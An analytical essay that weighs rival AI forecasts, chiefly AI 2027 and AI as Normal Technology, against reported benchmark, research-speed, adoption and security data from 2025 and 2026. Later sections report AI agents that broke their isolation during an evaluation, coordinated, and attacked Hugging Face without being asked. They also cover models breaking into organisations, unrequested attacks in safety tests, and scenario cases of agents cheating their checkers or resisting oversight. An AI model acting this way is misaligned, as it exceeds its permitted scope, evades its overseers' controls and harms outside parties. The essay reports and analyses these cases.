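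Opponents who work on a joint project seldom convert each other, even when they can run an experiment together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Learning when each side's intuition holds is a realistic goal for rival scenarios too.

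### What stories do to probability judgements

A vivid scenario can mislead readers as well as inform them. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

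The invasion and suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the invasion is an extra condition. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to imagine. Similarly, readers of *AI 2027* may find a takeover more believable once they know about the stolen weights and the 6–4 vote.

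Counter-scenarios have the same weakness. Yitz imagined a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest all delaying AI. The *AI 2027* team suggested, as a rough illustration, that each shock might have a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The team's story therefore had too little disruption, and Yitz's had more than anyone should expect.

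Explaining how an event could lead to a particular outcome tends to make that outcome seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported three experiments in which people showed less of this bias if they explained two possible outcomes instead of one, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. The bias shrank only if people found the alternative plausible. Reading a counter-scenario can therefore help correct a reader's confidence in the original, but a weak one may do little.

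Reading many stories can also lead people to overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, described an exercise in which political experts considered various ways Canada might hold together or break up. As they imagined the possibilities in more detail, the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers he called "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters. They could imagine how almost anything might happen, so they gave too much weight to each possibility.

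These experiments weren't about AI, and most of the events in them were simpler than an intelligence explosion. They still suggest that scenarios are good for finding possibilities and connections a reader has missed, but poor for judging how likely those possibilities are.

### Pairs, branches and grids

When opponents each write their own account, each side believes what it writes, but the accounts can be hard to compare if they take different forms. *AI 2027*, for example, is a story with dates, while *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay with no probabilities and few dates. The disagreement became much clearer once both sides wrote short statements about the same years. Kokotajlo and Laine also made progress when they moved from discussing their whole stories to discussing how fast a robot economy could double.

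Replies to a single scenario can also help people find what they disagree about. Steve Newman, who later helped organise the CSET workshop, objected that *AI 2027* was a bet against Amdahl's law. The *AI 2027* team thought superintelligence might take a hundred years of research without AI's help, but only about a year with it. Newman argued that for research to go 250 times faster, nearly every part of it has to speed up by about that much. If AI left even 1% of the work unchanged, the overall speedup could be at most 100 times.

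The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best people at every research task leaves no such human bottleneck. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments might still be a bottleneck. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of computing power as a typical one. If an AI surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps, it would get 100 times as much as that employee. The *AI 2027* team endorsed this reply. The dispute had narrowed from whether some tasks are hard to automate to the still difficult question of how far judgement about experiments can improve beyond the human range.

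Other objections turned out to matter less. The technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15% to 17%. The team accepted the figure but pointed out that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 15% to 17% in five or six weeks, so Azhar and the team could disagree about tariffs without disagreeing much about AI.

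A story with branches shows what might follow from a single decision. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares *AI 2027* to a "choose your own adventure" book. The endings of *AI 2027* split when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, which shows how much its authors think depends on a few people. But the endings also differ in whether researchers solve alignment, so the vote alone doesn't explain the result. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which would know that the company had caught it, didn't fight back before losing access to its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be less skilled at office politics than at research, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. He also conceded that the objection might make the slowdown ending less plausible.

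Both branches also share every event up to the vote, so neither fits the view of a reader who doubts that AI will automate research in 2027.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, covers a wider range of possibilities by using a grid. It places five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is, and gives each scenario two endings. *AI 2027* combines fast progress with concentrated development, but the grid treats them separately, since fast progress need not belong to a single company. In the "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work, and smaller models spread while American investment stalls. The centre says it didn't define the two dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. The scenarios also differ in many other ways, so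 readers can't attribute their different endings to speed or concentration alone.

### Prizes and bets

Kokotajlo's team offered its prizes to attract a wider range of complete stories, but it does not appear to have announced a winner. None of the 17 posts that the AI Futures Project lists on its blog for 2025 has a title announcing one. When the team reviewed the replies a few weeks after publication, it mentioned only one alternative scenario, Yitz's, which had not earned a prize. The team may have awarded a prize privately or later. Without published winners, readers can't tell whether the contest produced strong alternatives or attracted few entries.

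Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety work, ran a comparable contest that did choose winners. It planned to divide $225,000 among six entries and asked for new considerations that could influence its views on AI risk and on when advanced AI would arrive. This is a more direct way to look for cruxes, because an entry has to address something the judges believe, but it also depends heavily on which judges the organisers choose.

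The team had some success with bets. Diego Basch, for example, bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. But the team noticed that most of the bets people offered came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so it asked instead for bets on what would happen if there were one. Such bets could reveal disagreements about politics or defence that the larger dispute about timing hides.

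### How to read two rival scenarios

These results suggest a short procedure for a reader with two scenarios, here *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

1. **Find the first disagreement.** Ignore the endings and look for the earliest event that one author expects and the other doesn't. Here it is AI acquiring the judgement to run research without people, rather than the takeover in 2030.
2. **Replace the disputed words.** Put a concrete milestone in place of "AGI", and check whether each author says that something *will* happen, will *probably* happen or *could* happen.
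3. **Exchange one assumption at a time.** In *AI 2027*, a tight limit on experiments changes much more of the story than slow adoption does, so it deserves more attention.
4. **Estimate the assumptions before the stories.** Suppose you give automated research by 2030 a 40% chance, a rapid jump in capability after it 50%, and failed alignment after that 50%. All three together then have a 10% chance, however convincing the story is. If you compare several futures, make sure they don't overlap, include "none of these", and check that the total is 100%.
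5. **Write down what would change your mind.** Choose a date and an observation, and record your new estimate for each result before you know the answer. Then ask whether the other author expects the same observation. If so, it may still teach you something, but it probably won't bring the two of you closer together.

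## Forecasts of capability and AI research against the record of 2025 and 2026

As of late November 2026, several forecasts with specific dates for what AI can do and how much it helps AI research can be compared with results. Most of the deadlines have not passed, so most of these assessments could change.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system might top every benchmark reported for the leading models of 2025 by 2027 or 2028 | Both camps, November 2025 | Undecided, but on course |
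| High benchmark scores won't make the underlying work easy to automate | Narayanan and Kapoor, November 2025 | Supported so far |
| AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 | Both camps, November 2025 | Undecided, and doubtful for mathematics |
| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research won't speed up progress dramatically | Both camps, November 2025 | Undecided, but under strain |
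| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 4 times as fast in March 2027 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Roughly on pace, with wide uncertainty |
| AI will do many ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does | Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | Undecided, though coding came early |

### Benchmarks and time horizons

The two camps' joint essay acknowledged that AI might soon beat the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

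These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when it grew long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% for Astra with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The joint essay specified grading by each benchmark's own rules, so 62.7% is the fairer figure, and by that measure the benchmark isn't saturated yet.

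Time horizons have also grown quickly, by about tenfold a year according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update of early 2026. METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months implied only 3.3-fold growth a year. The commentary forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) predicted that by December AI would complete tasks about a day long with a 50% success rate. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's chart therefore can't show whether the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling faster, the input that moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for automated coding by five years.

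Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks has held up well. Epoch AI cites GDPval, an expensive OpenAI test built from realistic tasks in many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects remained muted. Slow adoption may explain some of that, so the muted effects aren't clear evidence that the test is misleading.

### Why shared successes favour neither camp

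A result favours one view only if that view made the result more likely. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(result | fast view) / P(result | slow view).

Suppose a reader considers the fast and slow views equally likely. If both camps gave steep benchmark gains a 90% chance, seeing those gains, however impressive, should leave the reader at even odds. But if the fast camp gave a doubling in the pace of AI progress by late 2026 a 45% chance and the slow camp gave it 15%, the doubling is three times as likely under the fast view. A reader who sees it should then raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to 75%.

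The ARC-AGI-3 result and the gap between tests and real work are weak evidence for either camp, because both camps had said in advance that these could happen. The pace of research inside AI companies is a better test because the camps made different predictions about it.

### Discovery

Results in mathematics are the strongest challenge to the agreed forecast about new science. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This longstanding conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together cover every link exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

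Anyone can check a Lean proof by rerunning it, without relying on the company. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result matters. Other claims are harder to assess. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says its model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The formalisation is an impressive translation, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

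The forecast has probably already failed in mathematics if independent discovery means finding a correct proof without human help. These results don't contradict it if discovery also requires the AI to choose a worthwhile question and test the answer in the physical world. A failed forecast would count against both camps, but less against Kokotajlo's team, which had barely accepted it.

### How fast AI research is going at Anthropic

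According to Asterisk, both camps in the joint essay also predicted that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else would become the bottleneck, so total progress before strong AGI would accelerate, "but not dramatically so".

The most detailed test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though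 other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the limits of this estimate. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't fully check the work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

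Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of research, which is met when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that model's contribution to be in line with current trends.

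METR thought the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

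On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to that decision, given METR's estimate. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that the public can't see enough of the forecasts to judge them. Anthropic's earlier finding that its pace had not doubled is therefore out of date, but a sustained doubling caused by AI remains partly a forecast.

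### What the other measures add

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a similar scale for more than sixty research tasks. On that scale, AI "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The next level is autonomous work with little or no human involvement.

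Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). If METR's estimate is about right, AI must also be helping substantially with work that people still lead.

The volume of code is a poor measure of that help. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a simple model of this relationship, multiplying code by 8 multiplies output by 8^*w*, where *w* is the weight of code in the work. A weight of one third doubles output. But in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, an eight-fold increase in code brought only 30% more releases, which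 corresponds to a weight of about one eighth.

Employees' self-reports are even less reliable. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a separate survey by METR (2026), published in May, the median estimates were that AI made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast.

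Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) tested some of them again with later tools, they took 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time. METR warns that the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI may be missing from the second trial, so the true effect could be much larger.

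Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the capabilities index raised productivity by 9%, less than the 15% at which progress would accelerate by itself. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points, so the doubling that employees reported would exceed the threshold if the internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. These reports cast doubt on the estimate, but they are too unreliable to refute it.

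METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a shortage of experiments slowing progress soon, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the elasticity of substitution. If researchers were 12 times as productive and computing power stayed fixed, algorithmic progress in the formula with equal weights would go about 2.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress would go about 1.8 or 2.2 times as fast. METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish the two cases, although the speedup has a ceiling only at the lower elasticity.

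Agents have done worse when they have to run a whole project. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor reported the same two case studies in August. Anthropic has since trained stronger models, but McCandlish says METR reached a similar conclusion about those models, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

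### Whether events are keeping up with AI 2027

In November 2025, *AI 2027* moved its forecasts to later dates, partly because of events since publication and partly because of improvements to its model, according to Asterisk. A year later, Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged METR's result to be several months ahead of the scenario.

METR's figure covers all progress, while the multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithmic progress, so that comparison requires a conversion. If a multiplier *m* speeds up half of progress, the overall speed-up is (*m* + 1)/2. The table counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

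| METR's estimate | Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Equivalent multiplier in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.0 |

The story has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, so 2.4 in October 2026 is roughly on pace. The lowest estimate would put Anthropic below the story's early 2026 level, and the highest would put it about five months ahead of the story's timeline. Applying the same 80% to every row is also a simplification.

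METR's result still surprised people who take fast takeoff seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The joint essay gave no number for "dramatically", so its authors could still disagree about whether a doubling counts. But *AI 2027* depended on research speeding up noticeably in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account did not. METR's result favours the faster view more clearly than any other result so far.

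A doubling could be the start of the explosion that follows in the story, where the multiplier rises from 4 to 25 in five months. It could also be the easy part of a process that slows down once people have handed over the work AI does best, so it doesn't confirm that the explosion will follow.

### Which work AI automated first

In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tried to automate three parts of his job. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for the GATE model, but its version lacked features and gave many wrong results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. The worst result was on publishing a finished article, which takes him about two hours of tedious copying. Claude couldn't copy the whole text out of Google Docs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

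He gave AI an even chance of building the interface by late 2027, publishing the article by mid-2028, and writing an article he liked by late 2028 or early 2029. The models he used are now several generations old, so the failures he saw are weaker evidence about today's systems than his ordering of the three tasks.

METR's measurements show the same ordering. Time horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, which mostly cover software tasks. Both grow at a similar rate, which Epoch AI puts at about two doublings a year. The gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so ordinary computer use was about three years behind software.

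The difference in payroll may explain part of the gap. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000 and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay near $70,000, so the software payroll is roughly nine times as large. Programs are also easier to check than prose.

This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that AI companies will pursue revenue, since most programmers do ordinary commercial work. It fits less well with their expectation that broad automation would come before the automation of AI research, because the companies used AI to speed up their own research while it still handled footnotes poorly. But Erdil and Barnett predicted only that many ordinary jobs would be automated before AI could do everything a researcher does, and neither has happened. Their prediction will be wrong if AI companies hand all of their research over to AI while most office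 jobs still need people.

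## Forecasts of adoption, defence and institutions against the record of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2026, only about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year was about thirteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technologies take decades to change ordinary work fits the survey figure better than it fits Anthropic's growth.

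### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of employers every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, or about 8 percentage points a year. If that rate continued, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. The OECD projects slightly slower adoption in its member countries, reaching about 45% by 2030, according to Коммерсантъ's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). Either pace would be much faster than that of electrification.

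The wording of the survey question has affected the measured trend. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used those answers to argue that business adoption was flat. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question was then changed to cover any business function. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to averages calculated in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Either the stall of 2025 was brief or the old question missed much of the growth.

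The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new term, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the fall in "yes" answers is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI. In the next survey, the "yes" share was 25.0%.

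Other sources give much higher figures, mainly because they cover different businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) uses data from the payments platform Ramp, which counts any firm that paid for AI during the month. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several such measures, including a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

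| Group covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US employers, representative sample | 25% |
| US employers with at least 250 staff | 41% |
| Ramp's US customers | 57% |
| Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 69% |
| Graduates of Goldman Sachs's programme | 86% |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90% |

None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any increase in earnings. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap between trying a tool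 and reorganising work around it.

### Revenue and the heaviest users

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion a year later, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

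If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, more than OpenBrain's $35 billion in *AI 2027*. So far, slow diffusion has not left the leading developers short of money. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, may be smaller than it looks. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

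Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms in Ramp's sample provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers (Inc. Russia, 2026). In October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200, more than 600 times as much. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose.

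The AI Futures Project had argued that the most aggressive adopters, rather than average ones, set the pace, and these figures are consistent with that. AI developers are among those adopters, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

But dependence on a few customers also makes the money less secure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. OpenAI's position is weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months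 and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. That report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. If heavy users cut back, developers could face the shortage of money that slows AI in Yitz's story.

When prices fall, AI revenue can grow slowly even while use grows rapidly. Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, but the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21%. If all the spending had been at that average price, use would have grown by about 29% in one month.

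### More code than software

The clearest evidence on why heavy use has had modest effects comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. It covers three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task unsupervised.

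With all three generations, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The eight-fold increase in lines that Narayanan and Kapoor mention came from the second generation alone, which raised releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people still having to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. With this elasticity, in the earlier formula for two equally weighted inputs, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. If the stage after that worked the same way, its output would rise by only about 10%. The measured gains are larger, which is consistent with the researchers'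 finding that agents also help at later stages.

More releases may not mean more useful software. One study found that new applications have become more common in three of four online marketplaces, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of them. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could be a large omission because companies spend the most on AI.

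Narayanan and Kapoor can cite this study as evidence that human bottlenecks persist even where AI writes most of the code. Kokotajlo's team can point out that the effect on commits grew from 40% to 180% over three generations of tools in about four years, and that the latest agents do more than write code. The limit set by human bottlenecks rises when AI takes over reviewing, but we can't tell from the data how soon that will happen.

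### Young workers

If AI were replacing people, the effect might appear first in hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In Laine's story, companies similarly keep their staff but stop hiring juniors, though he expected this to go much further by now.

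AI did not necessarily cause the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, because technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring. Surveys of employers show little effect so far. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. But the survey covered small businesses, and an owner who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not count that as a change. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the next three years as well. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

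Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change in ordinary firms has held up well, except on how quickly firms first try AI tools. Its success is only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo's team expected most people's jobs to survive until after the decisive events inside an AI company. For the same reason, growth in users does not show that those events are coming.

### How close the defenders are

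Buterin's defensive scenario depends on capable AI existing outside the leading company. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. If capability doubles every four months, a leader seven months ahead is about 3.4 times as capable. A lag of four to seven months is longer than the three months that would have made Kokotajlo more optimistic about defence, and the upper end exceeds the six months he feared would be too long.

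No company has kept a clear lead in public tests. On ARC-AGI-3, an Anthropic model had the best score in July 2026 and an OpenAI model in September. On an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the two companies were tied on 7 September, and Anthropic led by the end of the month. Business customers are also divided fairly evenly between them, according to Inc. Russia's report of Ramp's data.

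That is less concentrated than the world of *AI 2027*, but public scores understate the gap between open models and the best private ones. When OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, it had not released the model that wrote them. It also gives only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Restricting access in this way can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI is preparing models for cybersecurity, and Google released a version of Gemini for such work in September. But open models lag only briefly, so a hospital may have just four to seven months to install repairs before criminals can download a model with comparable hacking skills. Judging by Kent Applied's figures, that would probably be hard. In early October, 63% of health and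 social care businesses said they had not used AI at all in the previous two weeks, and nursing homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious test came between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, and it found no plan to gain power.

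Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably caused it. A nine-day investigation is quick by the standards of computer security, but Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would make about fifteen months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

Other incidents suggest that the problem wasn't limited to one test. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. These conditions differ from public use,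 so the 29.2% figure isn't the chance of such an attack there.

These events bear differently on Buterin's three preconditions:

- **Local physical security.** The breaches were digital and did not test whether people could keep control of police, armies or robots.
- **No simultaneous hacking of every defence.** No AI system attacked every country or city at once, so the precondition survives. But one software package reached 15 systems, which illustrates how shared software can connect defences that look independent.
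- **No control over what everyone believes.** ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users give one company unusual reach. Its rivals' reach makes complete control less likely, and none of the incidents involved an attempt at it.

The breach counts more against an assumption that Buterin shares with Narayanan and Kapoor, that people can confine AI systems and check what they are doing. The agents bypassed their isolation from one another and cooperated on a large scale. This lends some support to Finnveden's worry that similar AIs would work together against people. But the agents all came from one company and one evaluation, so the case is weak evidence that AIs from competing companies would cooperate in the same way.

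It also shows that defenders outside the company responsible can notice an attack, which is useful against agents that leave traces, as these did. Buterin's argument depends on the defences working against a superintelligence that has prepared for them, which no event of 2026 could test.

### Rules and pauses before and after harm

Institutions responded in 2026. To judge whether they adapted in time, we need to know if they acted before harm occurred and if anyone could enforce their promises.

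| Step | Date | Relation to the July breach | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Before, and it loosened a safeguard | Does not apply |
| EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | 2 August 2026 | Lawmakers set the date in 2024 | European Commission |
| OpenAI pauses some training | August 2026 | After | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | September 2026 | After another escape | OpenAI |
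| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | After, but before the model's public release | OpenAI |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | After | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | Legislators passed it before | New York State |

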